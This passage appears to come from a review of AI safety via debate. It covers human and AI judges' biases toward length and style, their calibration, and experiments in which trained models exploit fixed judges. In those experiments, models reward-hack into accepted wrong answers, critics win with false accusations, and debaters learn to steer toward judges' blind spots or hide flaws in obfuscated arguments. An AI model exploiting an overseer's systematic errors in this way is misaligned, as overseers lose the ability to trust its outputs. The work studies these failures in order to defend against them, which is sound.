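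The style difference covers length, headings, bold text and lists, each with its own weight. The corrected ranking uses only the models' strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later introduced a correction for emotionally expressive answers on the same website. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for loading time.

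The most detailed recent estimates are those of Zilinskas and colleagues, who compared answers on formatting, length and language at once. For each feature, they estimated how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of it than its rival:

| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of winning between equally strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
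| Bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

Each effect is small in a single vote but can add up in a ranking, because a model tends to write in the same style. Correcting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA ranking in July 2026, the website's own correction raised GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and lowered Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

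Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Debate judges also read several rounds, so appearance may affect them less than it affects someone comparing two answers after one exchange. However, users chose whether to continue, and those who did may already have been more careful readers.

Length made almost no difference in *SocialArena*, where the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. The judges had detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, which may have kept them focused on content. But the answers were short pieces of role-play with less room for padding, so the result is only weak evidence that written criteria or checklists reduce length bias.

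### When length and polish signal quality

These preferences may not be mistakes. A longer answer may contain more evidence, and someone who understands a subject may explain it more clearly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their correction could remove quality along with bias, since a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which journal articles with longer reviews later gathered more citations.

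Zilinskas and colleagues tested this objection by comparing the rankings with tests of AI capability that do not rely on users' votes. Correcting for style moved the rankings further from measured capability, but it should have moved them closer if preferences for style were pure bias. For the 38 models also covered by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability, the uncorrected ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. The correlation fell to 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and to 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. Correcting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six narrower tests.

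All of those differences could be due to chance, and the comparison with the index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that moved furthest. Capability tests may also miss things that users reasonably value, such as clarity. Still, the results don't support the idea that removing style makes a ranking more accurate. In ordinary use, good style seems to accompany good content often enough to be some evidence of it.

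Style is not safe to rely on, even though longer reviews may be better on average. In the padding trial, raters rewarded length even when Goldberg and colleagues had made sure that it added nothing. Suppose that among ordinary writers the more detailed of two answers is right 60% of the time. A judge with no other information should choose it. But if the debater with the wrong answer always supplies more detail, the same rule makes the judge wrong every time. Equal word limits prevent most of the problem with length, but debaters can still differ in jargon, formatting and tone.

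## Whether judges know when they are wrong

A mistaken verdict does less harm if the judge doubts it, because the people running the training can give it less weight or send the case to another judge. A judge who is wrong but certain gives them no reason to review the case, so the mistake gets full weight in training.

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. If a dishonest debater left the judge 60% convinced of a wrong answer, that debater scored −0.74 and the honest opponent scored −1.32. If the judge ended up 99% convinced, the scores were −0.01 and −6.64. They hoped that when a debate became too complicated to follow, the judge would report being unsure instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer, but this works only if judges are well calibrated.

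### Scoring honest confidence

Michael and colleagues scored judges with a logarithmic rule, under which judges earn the best score on average by reporting how confident they really are. The same is true of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the right answer, so lower is better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

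Suppose a judge's chance of being right is q and the judge reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Squaring the difference is essential. If the rule used the plain difference, a judge who was 70% sure would do best by claiming to be certain.

Judges with the same accuracy can get very different scores. Suppose A and B each judge 100 debates and get 80 right. A is 90% confident in 60 verdicts and gets 54 of them right, and is 65% confident in the other 40 and gets 26 right. B is 95% confident in every verdict.

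| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Average logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.66 | −0.92 |
| Verdicts below 70% confidence | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts among these | 14 | 0 |

If a supervisor reviews every verdict below 70% confidence, the review covers 14 of A's 20 mistakes and none of B's. Good calibration is not enough to help a supervisor find mistakes, because a judge who said 80% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would give no clue about which 20 verdicts were wrong.

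### How debate changes confidence

Michael and colleagues measured calibration by grouping final verdicts into ten-percentage-point bands of confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band. The average gap was 11 points in debates between people and 17 points in consultancies with people. When GPT-4 argued, the gap was 16 points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Some of this is chance, because even perfectly calibrated judges would show a gap of several points in samples this small.

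Judges were overconfident in all four settings when they were at least 90% confident in an answer. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in these debates and overconfident in consultancies with people.

Overconfidence lowered judges' scores under the logarithmic rule. Judges of debates between people averaged −0.89 points, including the deduction for extra rounds. If they had made the same choices but stated 84% confidence every time, they would have averaged about −0.77. In consultancies with people, judges averaged −1.24, and would have averaged about −1.03 if they had stated 74% every time. These judges had good conditions for learning because they saw the right answer after every debate and competed on a leaderboard. Judges supervising an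 AI system on questions nobody can answer cannot get that feedback.

Khan and colleagues found that calibration varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, mainly because some judges handled consultants who argued for the wrong answer much better than other judges did.

In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges' average Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate average and much better than the consultancy average. Judges were overconfident under both protocols, especially when more than 80% confident. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by about 20 points after consultancy and about 10 points after debate.

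Less confident judges were also easier for a consultant to mislead. Among judges who started with the right answer but were at most 40% confident in it, 40.7% switched to the wrong answer after consultancy and 11.8% after debate. For those who started at least 70% confident, the figures were 26.7% and 13.1%.

Carro and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Confidence rose at every stage, whether or not accuracy did:

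| Stage | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Discussion among human judges, following a debate | 63.0% → 62.2% | 65.8 → 71.1 |

Judges were more confident after consultancy than after debate, even though they were less accurate. People may not treat the confidence scale as a probability, so a confidence of 68 does not necessarily mean that a judge expects to be right 68% of the time. Comparing confidence between the two groups is safer, because both used the same scale.

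### Keeping only confident verdicts

Judges are often overconfident, but their confidence can still help separate better verdicts from worse ones. Carro and colleagues pooled judgements from their debate and discussion conditions and discarded those below a chosen level of confidence. Accuracy was 61.3% for all judgements, 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with at least 85.

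The stricter threshold of 85 kept only 27.6% of the judgements. If the pool consisted of the 219 people in the debate and human discussion conditions, about 60 judgements remained, and the 75.0% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

For every 100 judgements, discarding those with a stated confidence below 85 removed about 32 wrong ones and 41 right ones. The discarded judgements were therefore right about 56% of the time, slightly better than guessing, so giving them a small weight instead would preserve some information. One in four of the remaining judgements was still wrong.

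In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, keeping only verdicts with at least 95% confidence would have reduced the error rate by a quarter, from 16% to 12%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the confidence threshold of 85 reduced the error rate by about a third.

Filtering also changes which questions the AI system learns from. Judges are probably least confident on hard questions, which are the ones debate is meant to help with. If nobody reviews the discarded cases, the system gets little training on those questions.

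### Confidence after independent research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that judges who had time to check the facts grew more confident in wrong answers. Unlike a consultant, the AI system in their experiments gave its own answer, and the judges knew that the system was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. People can do this without recognising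 the model's mistakes, as long as they know the limits of their knowledge. The strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions that people can answer and the model can't.

Their first experiment tested whether people could do better on questions outside their knowledge. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave a new probability. The researchers chose questions so that the model's direct answers were right three times out of four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which amounted to a debate with one turn per side.

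Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Participants who had read both arguments were 73% accurate and those who had not were 69% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not when the model was wrong. They had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

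However, the same participants had slightly worse Brier scores. The others had relied more heavily on the model, which was usually right. A judge who gives 75% to every answer from an AI system that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated without checking anything, but would no longer be calibrated if the system became less honest. Good calibration in an experiment is therefore reassuring only if judges are also less confident when the AI system is wrong.

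The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the participants followed these steps:

1. They stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
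3. Half of them also read a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.
4. They stated their probabilities again.
5. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and stated their final probabilities.

The research questions did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, about the same as GPT-4's 75%. In both groups, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they did their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. But confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave participants some ability to tell them apart.

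Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. An explanation can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one of those statements. Non-experts may also have found mostly misleading or irrelevant material on these subjects. Having some participants do the research before seeing GPT-4's answer would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

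A separate group of ten people worked without any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answer made good researchers worse, but their results suggest some people could answer these questions well through research alone.

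The two forms of help brought no benefit, but this does not show that debate fails. Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They tested only simple forms of help on two-choice questions, and none of their participants saw debaters answer each other over several turns. Experts also judged only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions likely to help a non-expert.

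The rise in confidence is more relevant to debate, because it could occur whenever a judge knows or guesses which answer the AI system prefers. But a debate between two copies of one model normally hides that preference. A judge who checks facts between rounds could still become attached to whichever side seemed right at first, though the opposing debater would have a reason to point out evidence against that side.

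### Peer reviewers and examiners

Many conferences ask reviewers to state their confidence, but there is little evidence on whether confident reviewers are more accurate. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) examined borderline papers, with average scores between 5 and 6, and found that average confidence was nearly the same for accepted papers (3.58 on a five-point scale) and rejected ones (3.61). This does not show whether confidence was related to accuracy, since a reviewer can be confident and correct in favouring a paper or in opposing it.

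*Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) found that higher confidence went with harsher decisions at leading AI conferences. It concludes that confidence scores are relatively reliable because they match the text of the reviews. But a reviewer who misunderstands a paper can write a confident review and give it a matching confidence score. A better test would take papers reviewed by two committees, as in the NeurIPS experiments, and check whether confident reviewers' scores predict the other committee's decision better than less confident reviewers' scores do.

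The evidence on examiners is more direct but comes from a small study of mathematics and physics marking, not essay marking. *An exploration of self-confidence and insight into marking accuracy* (Nádas and Suto, 2008) compared experienced GCSE examiners with graduates who knew the subject but had never marked an exam, six of each per subject. Everyone marked a practice batch, attended a meeting where they learned the principal examiner's marks, then marked a larger batch. The participants also rated their own accuracy from "very inaccurately" to "very accurately".

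The graduates' accuracy was very similar to the experienced examiners' in both subjects. In mathematics, the graduates still rated themselves significantly lower on the practice batch, even after the meeting, but the difference was no longer significant after the larger batch. In physics, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly at any stage. The mathematics examiners' confidence therefore partly reflected experience rather than accuracy, so giving extra weight to the most confident would have favoured the experienced examiners without making the marks more accurate. Each examiner gave one rating for a whole batch, so the ratings cannot show whether examiners know which of their marks are wrong.

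## What happens when debaters are trained against a judge's errors

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the judges' verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters over a very large number of debates, with each verdict making the winning way of arguing more likely in later ones. In such training, a judge's overall error rate matters less than whether the errors follow a pattern that debaters can learn.

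### Random and systematic errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that random errors "should wash out over the course of training", which leaves only systematic errors to worry about. A systematic error is a bias that may appear only with certain questions or arguments. It can be rare in ordinary judging but still completely predictable.

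Suppose two judges each accept 10% of the wrong answers that an untrained debater defends. Judge A's mistakes are random, so every wrong answer has a 10% chance of winning. Judge B always accepts one kind of misleading argument, which the debater uses 10% of the time before training, and rejects all the others. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that the debater uses an argument that wins instead of one that loses. Against judge B, those odds rise from 1 to 9 before training to 32 to 9 after five rounds, when the debater wins 78% of the time, and 1,024 to 9 after ten rounds, when it wins 99% of the time. Against judge A, no misleading argument works better than any other, so wrong answers continue to win 10% of the time.

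Random errors still make training slower. It takes about 43 times as many verdicts to show which answer a judge favours if the judge errs at random 40% of the time rather than 10%. But as long as the judge is right more than half the time, the right answer earns more reward on average, and training pushes debaters towards it.

Whether an error is random can depend on what the debaters know. When many judges share the work, their individual tastes partly cancel out, but a debater that can tell which judge it faces could exploit that person's taste. If a second model predicts people's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, its mistakes stay the same until somebody retrains it, so debaters could exploit them even if no human judge would make them. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model imitating them adds few of its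 own.

### Training against a fixed judge

Evidence that training leads models to exploit judges' errors comes from experiments without an opposing debater. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that RLHF can encourage a model to produce convincing but factually flawed answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the process with AI judges. Two small language models practised school mathematics problems and earned rewards when a judge accepted their solutions. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, and Wang did not change the judge during training. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two models with three judges from the same family:

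| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Model's accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Middle | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Smallest | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |

The judges' error rates were much higher after training than before, because the model had moved towards wrong answers the judges tended to accept. The judges themselves had not become worse. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

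When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, it ended training at 32% accuracy, so the training method alone does not explain the fall to 9%. The method may explain why accuracy did not improve under the largest judge, since accuracy did not clearly improve with correct rewards either. The larger model gained about 5 percentage points from correct rewards.

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the models fooled the more discerning judges less often. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and model determines how quickly hacking begins. Two comparisons planned in advance contradicted the idea that it does, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the gap's effect from that of the judge's own ability. In most pairings, the judge was larger than the model it judged, whereas debate is meant for judges less capable than the debaters.

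### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether an opponent prevents this kind of exploitation. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The critic gained whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

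The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Averaging eight votes removes much of the judge's random error, but the baseline model still learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% in the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Avoiding the later decline is probably more important than the extra two points, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when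 to stop the baseline training.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's responses. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, without such restrictions, "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training.

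Rewards had more influence than instructions. In the main version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded because attacking earned a higher reward. The effect could also be beneficial. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly.

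They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to make false accusations, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, although its replies became more aggressive too. An extra turn can therefore partly compensate for a weak judge, even when neither side argues as its designers hoped.

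Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that had more mixed results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism, and exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the untrained model had already largely mastered the problems, so Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. The two experiments suggest that an opponent can protect a judge or become another source of exploitation, depending on how well matched the two roles are.

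All these trained debaters faced AI judges, so the results do not show how much training would teach debaters to exploit human judges. The judge and debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment came from the same family of models, and a person may have different weaknesses. The altered detective debates suggest that people also favour longer arguments, so the critic's first tactic might work on them too. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject because a critic can point to a definite mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in their summary of the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that developers also care about qualities that are harder to check, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

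### How much systematic error is acceptable

Buhl and colleagues place the judge's errors within a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI system that carries out AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
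2. With such play, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after the company starts using the system.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends on the judges. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions that nobody can check. On those questions, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to establish, and leave open what level of systematic error is "low enough".

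Whether an error rate is acceptable depends partly on how many errors it would take to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as damaging as possible. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions before the company resets it, and successful sabotage requires at least 50 harmful ones. A 0.1% error rate would allow about 10 harmful actions and a 1% rate would allow about 100, so only the lower rate would be acceptable.

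These are error rates for the trained system, however, and nobody has a general way to calculate them from a judge's error rate. Using the judge's error rate in their place would be unreliable, since in Wang's results the share of wrong answers that the largest judge accepted nearly tripled during training.

Repeated checks help much more with random errors than with systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues propose that a company use a research paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a false claim, the claim would get through ten debates about one time in ten million. But if judges reliably believe the claim, it will get through all ten.

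Buhl and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to make mistakes when the consequences are severe, which is one reason for optimism. But training may also concentrate errors where people do not notice them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this about AI-generated research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers recognise 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90, the reviewers will find nothing wrong, although ten kinds of mistake remain. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know what to look for.

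### Letting a debater overrule the judge

One way to reduce the damage is to change the debate instead of the judge. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. A more exact version of this idea assumes that the judge makes few mistakes but that nobody knows where they are. It has four parts:

1. The judge is a random function, H: X → ΔY. Here X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. The same question may therefore receive different answers on different occasions.
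2. The judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. A distribution μ describes how often each question occurs.
3. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to overrule the judge. The chance that a question drawn from μ belongs to this set must be no more than ε.
4. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

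If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change the judge's answers to ten of them. If Alice's case needs favourable answers to all of three questions, Bob can defeat it by changing one of those answers. But if she has 11 separate arguments, each resting on a different question and each enough on its own, at least one survives.

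The rule protects against false statements because Bob can choose exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers. But Bob can also defeat a true statement if it has too little independent support.

Bob's set would usually be too large to write down. Developers could instead save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the judge. They would reset the copy after each question so that it could not adjust its choices as it went along. They would also test it on random questions from μ to check that it stayed within the limit. The copy would need to have planned for every way the debate might develop, which may be too difficult for a real system. A system with limited computing power could overrule only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently.

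### Which questions reach the judge

A more basic problem is that the fraction ε depends on which questions the judge is asked. Judges may do well on the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters influence which questions a judge has to answer, and can learn to steer debates towards ones the judge tends to get wrong.

Suppose the judge is poor at one unusual type of question:

| Type of question | Share of ordinary questions | Share of questions in trained debates | Judge's error rate |
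|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 1.2% | 90% | 75% |
| All others | 98.8% | 10% | 0.1% |

This judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but on 67.5% of those that arise in debates with trained debaters, so a test on ordinary questions would make the judge look excellent. A judge who answered every physics question with Newton's laws would have a similar weakness. The answers would be accurate for nearly everything in daily life but wrong for objects moving close to the speed of light, and a dishonest debater would have a reason to steer the debate toward such objects.

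The choice of distribution also affects how many errors Bob can correct by overruling the judge. If the 1% limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can correct all the mistakes in this example, because they make up just under 1% of such questions. But developers would need to know what counts as an ordinary question and how common each type is. If the limit applies to questions in trained debates, developers can sample the transcripts, but Bob can correct only 1% of the answers even though 67.5% are wrong.

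According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper on judge hacking by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes diverse panels of judges as a possible defence. It also argues that judges need to be reliable on the worst claims that debaters can reach, which average accuracy does not guarantee. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment measured only average performance, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for claims that would fool the judge.

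Critics of the proposal to let Bob overrule the judge have asked how developers could choose ε when many of the questions have no answer key. One reply is that developers could give a sample of the questions to teams of experts with more time, then compare their answers with the judge's. This would help only if the experts are more accurate than the judge and the developers know μ. Another reply is that developers could increase ε until the system stops making useful progress, then reduce it slightly. This would provide about as much protection as possible while still allowing useful progress, but it would not show that the protection is enough.

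Another objection is that the rule may make the judge useless on specialised questions. For example, suppose a judge always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the judge's answer to every one of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove the answer without the judge. The same could happen in medicine if questions about a rare disease made up less than 1% of the total. Limiting μ to questions about that disease would weaken the objection, but developers would need to estimate the judge's error rate on that disease alone.

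### Arguments that nobody can refute

Better judges would not fix every failure of debate. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI used people as debaters to look for such failures. Barnes and Christiano (2020) explain this approach in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, reasoning that if non-experts cannot get helpful answers from human experts, they will probably also struggle to get them from AI systems with superhuman expertise.

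One problem was that a debater could use an ambiguous term with different meanings in different parts of an argument, so that each part seemed correct but the conclusion did not follow. A judge who sees only the last point in dispute may never notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent, makes this trick harder because it exposes inconsistent answers.

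The same experiments produced obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, but all look equally sound. An opponent who must name the false step has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it. The rest of the time, the judge correctly confirms that the chosen step is sound, but the debate still reaches the wrong verdict because the false argument stands.

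*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol whose rewards are meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Bob can doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and he gives each a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

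The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is unstable. If Bob raised each probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance that every step is true would jump from 37% to 90%. The same change in a three-step argument would raise it only from 99.7% to 99.97%. Buhl and colleagues explain that the protocol gives no answer when a question is unstable, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about this research, reports that if stability holds, debaters are honest whenever both play close to their best possible game.

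That result still depends on the judge. Unlike cross-examination, prover-estimator debate does not punish a debater for changing the meaning of a term. People, or a model imitating them, must also still decide the smallest claims. If the judge reliably accepts one that is false, Bob does best by giving it a high probability, and Alice can build an argument on it.

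## An estimate of the error that judging adds

Experiments that trained debaters have used AI judges, so we can only estimate how much error human verdicts would add to training. A rough estimate takes three steps: converting agreement between judges into accuracy, converting accuracy into a training signal, and then adding bias. Each step depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

### From agreement to accuracy

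On questions without an answer key, developers can measure how often two judges agree but not how often they are right. Suppose each judge decides a two-way question correctly with probability p. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². If a is the probability that they agree, then

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

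p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Judges who agree on 70% of questions would therefore each be right about 82% of the time. This makes four assumptions:

1. The judges are equally accurate.
2. They err independently, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.
3. All the questions are equally hard.
4. The judges are right more often than they are wrong. Two judges who were right only 18% of the time would also agree on 70% of questions.

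*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) applied the same reasoning to 290 American criminal trials in which the judge had told researchers what verdict they would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials, which implies that the jury was right in 87%. Spencer considers this figure optimistic because judge and jury hear the same evidence, so misleading testimony may fool both. The jury's accuracy would be 82% if shared errors and differences in difficulty between trials raised agreement by 6.5 percentage points, and 78% if they raised it by 11.5 points.

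Differences in difficulty between cases can have this effect even when the errors on each case are independent. Suppose judge and jury are each always right in half the cases and right 64% of the time in the other half. They would agree in 77% of cases, but each would be right in only 82%.

A shared bias can make the formula much less accurate. Suppose two judges both believe the same lies on 20% of questions, and are independently right 75% of the time on the rest. They agree on 70% of questions, from which the formula infers that each is right about 82% of the time, but each is right only 60% of the time. Training pushes debaters towards lies that judges tend to believe, so the assumption of independence becomes less plausible as training continues.

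The formula also overstates accuracy when one verdict is much more common than the other. The 2021 NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, which would again imply 87% accuracy. But committees that rejected the same share of papers at random would have agreed on 65%, which the formula would convert to 77% accuracy.

For weak judges, the formula is too imprecise to be useful. Two independent judges who were each right 57.6% of the time would agree on only 51.2% of questions. Even with 400 pairs of verdicts, the margin of error for agreement is about 5 points, so 51% agreement would be compatible with any accuracy from 50% to about 67%.

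### From accuracy to training signal

Suppose the winner of each debate gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. The right side earns p on average and the wrong side earns 1 − p, so the average advantage of being right is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This gap is 1 with a perfect judge, 0.63 with a judge who is right 82% of the time and 0.15 with one who is right 57.6% of the time. Random variation in the rewards makes a small gap hard to detect. Averaging over n verdicts reduces that variation by a factor of √n, so a gap one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many verdicts to detect. Compared with a perfect judge, training therefore needs roughly

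1 / (2p − 1)²

times as many verdicts. This is 2.5 times for judges who agree on 70% of questions. At 57.6%, the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges after a debate, it is about 43 times.

The formula assumes that judges err at random, that they are equally accurate on every question, and that rewards vary by the same amount regardless of who judges. The last assumption is only approximately true, since a more accurate judge gives more consistent verdicts on the same question.

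Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a similar relationship for models that learn from people's choices between two answers. They proved that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n)

where ε is the share of choices recorded the wrong way round, d is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number of choices. Since ε is 1 − p, keeping this limit constant requires 1/(2p − 1)² times as many choices. The proof covers a simplified kind of model and choices reversed at random.

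*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. In its analysis, training time grows as 1/(2p − 1), so training with a judge who is 57.6% accurate takes only 6.6 times as long as with a perfect judge. The paper's main equation describes the average course of training and leaves out the variation from limited samples, so it probably fits best when each training step averages over many verdicts. Human verdicts are expensive, so debate training may have few per step, which makes the squared formula the more cautious choice.

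### Adding bias

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, changing one debater's style shifted verdicts towards that debater by 8.6 percentage points. If only the wrong side had this advantage, an accuracy of 57.6% would fall to 49.0%. The wrong side would then earn slightly more reward on average, and more verdicts would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

This calculation combines two studies with different tasks, judges and debaters, so it is an illustration, not a measurement. The numbers are also uncertain. The signal reverses only if the shift exceeds 7.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The 57.6% figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

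The same step can be done with data from the detective experiment alone. Judges of the unaltered debates were right about 51% of the time. The totals in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the right side had the altered style and about 43% when the wrong side had it, assuming equal numbers of people judged each kind. The 43% has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is not clearly below half. When judges are barely better than guessing, even a small bias could make them wrong more often than right.

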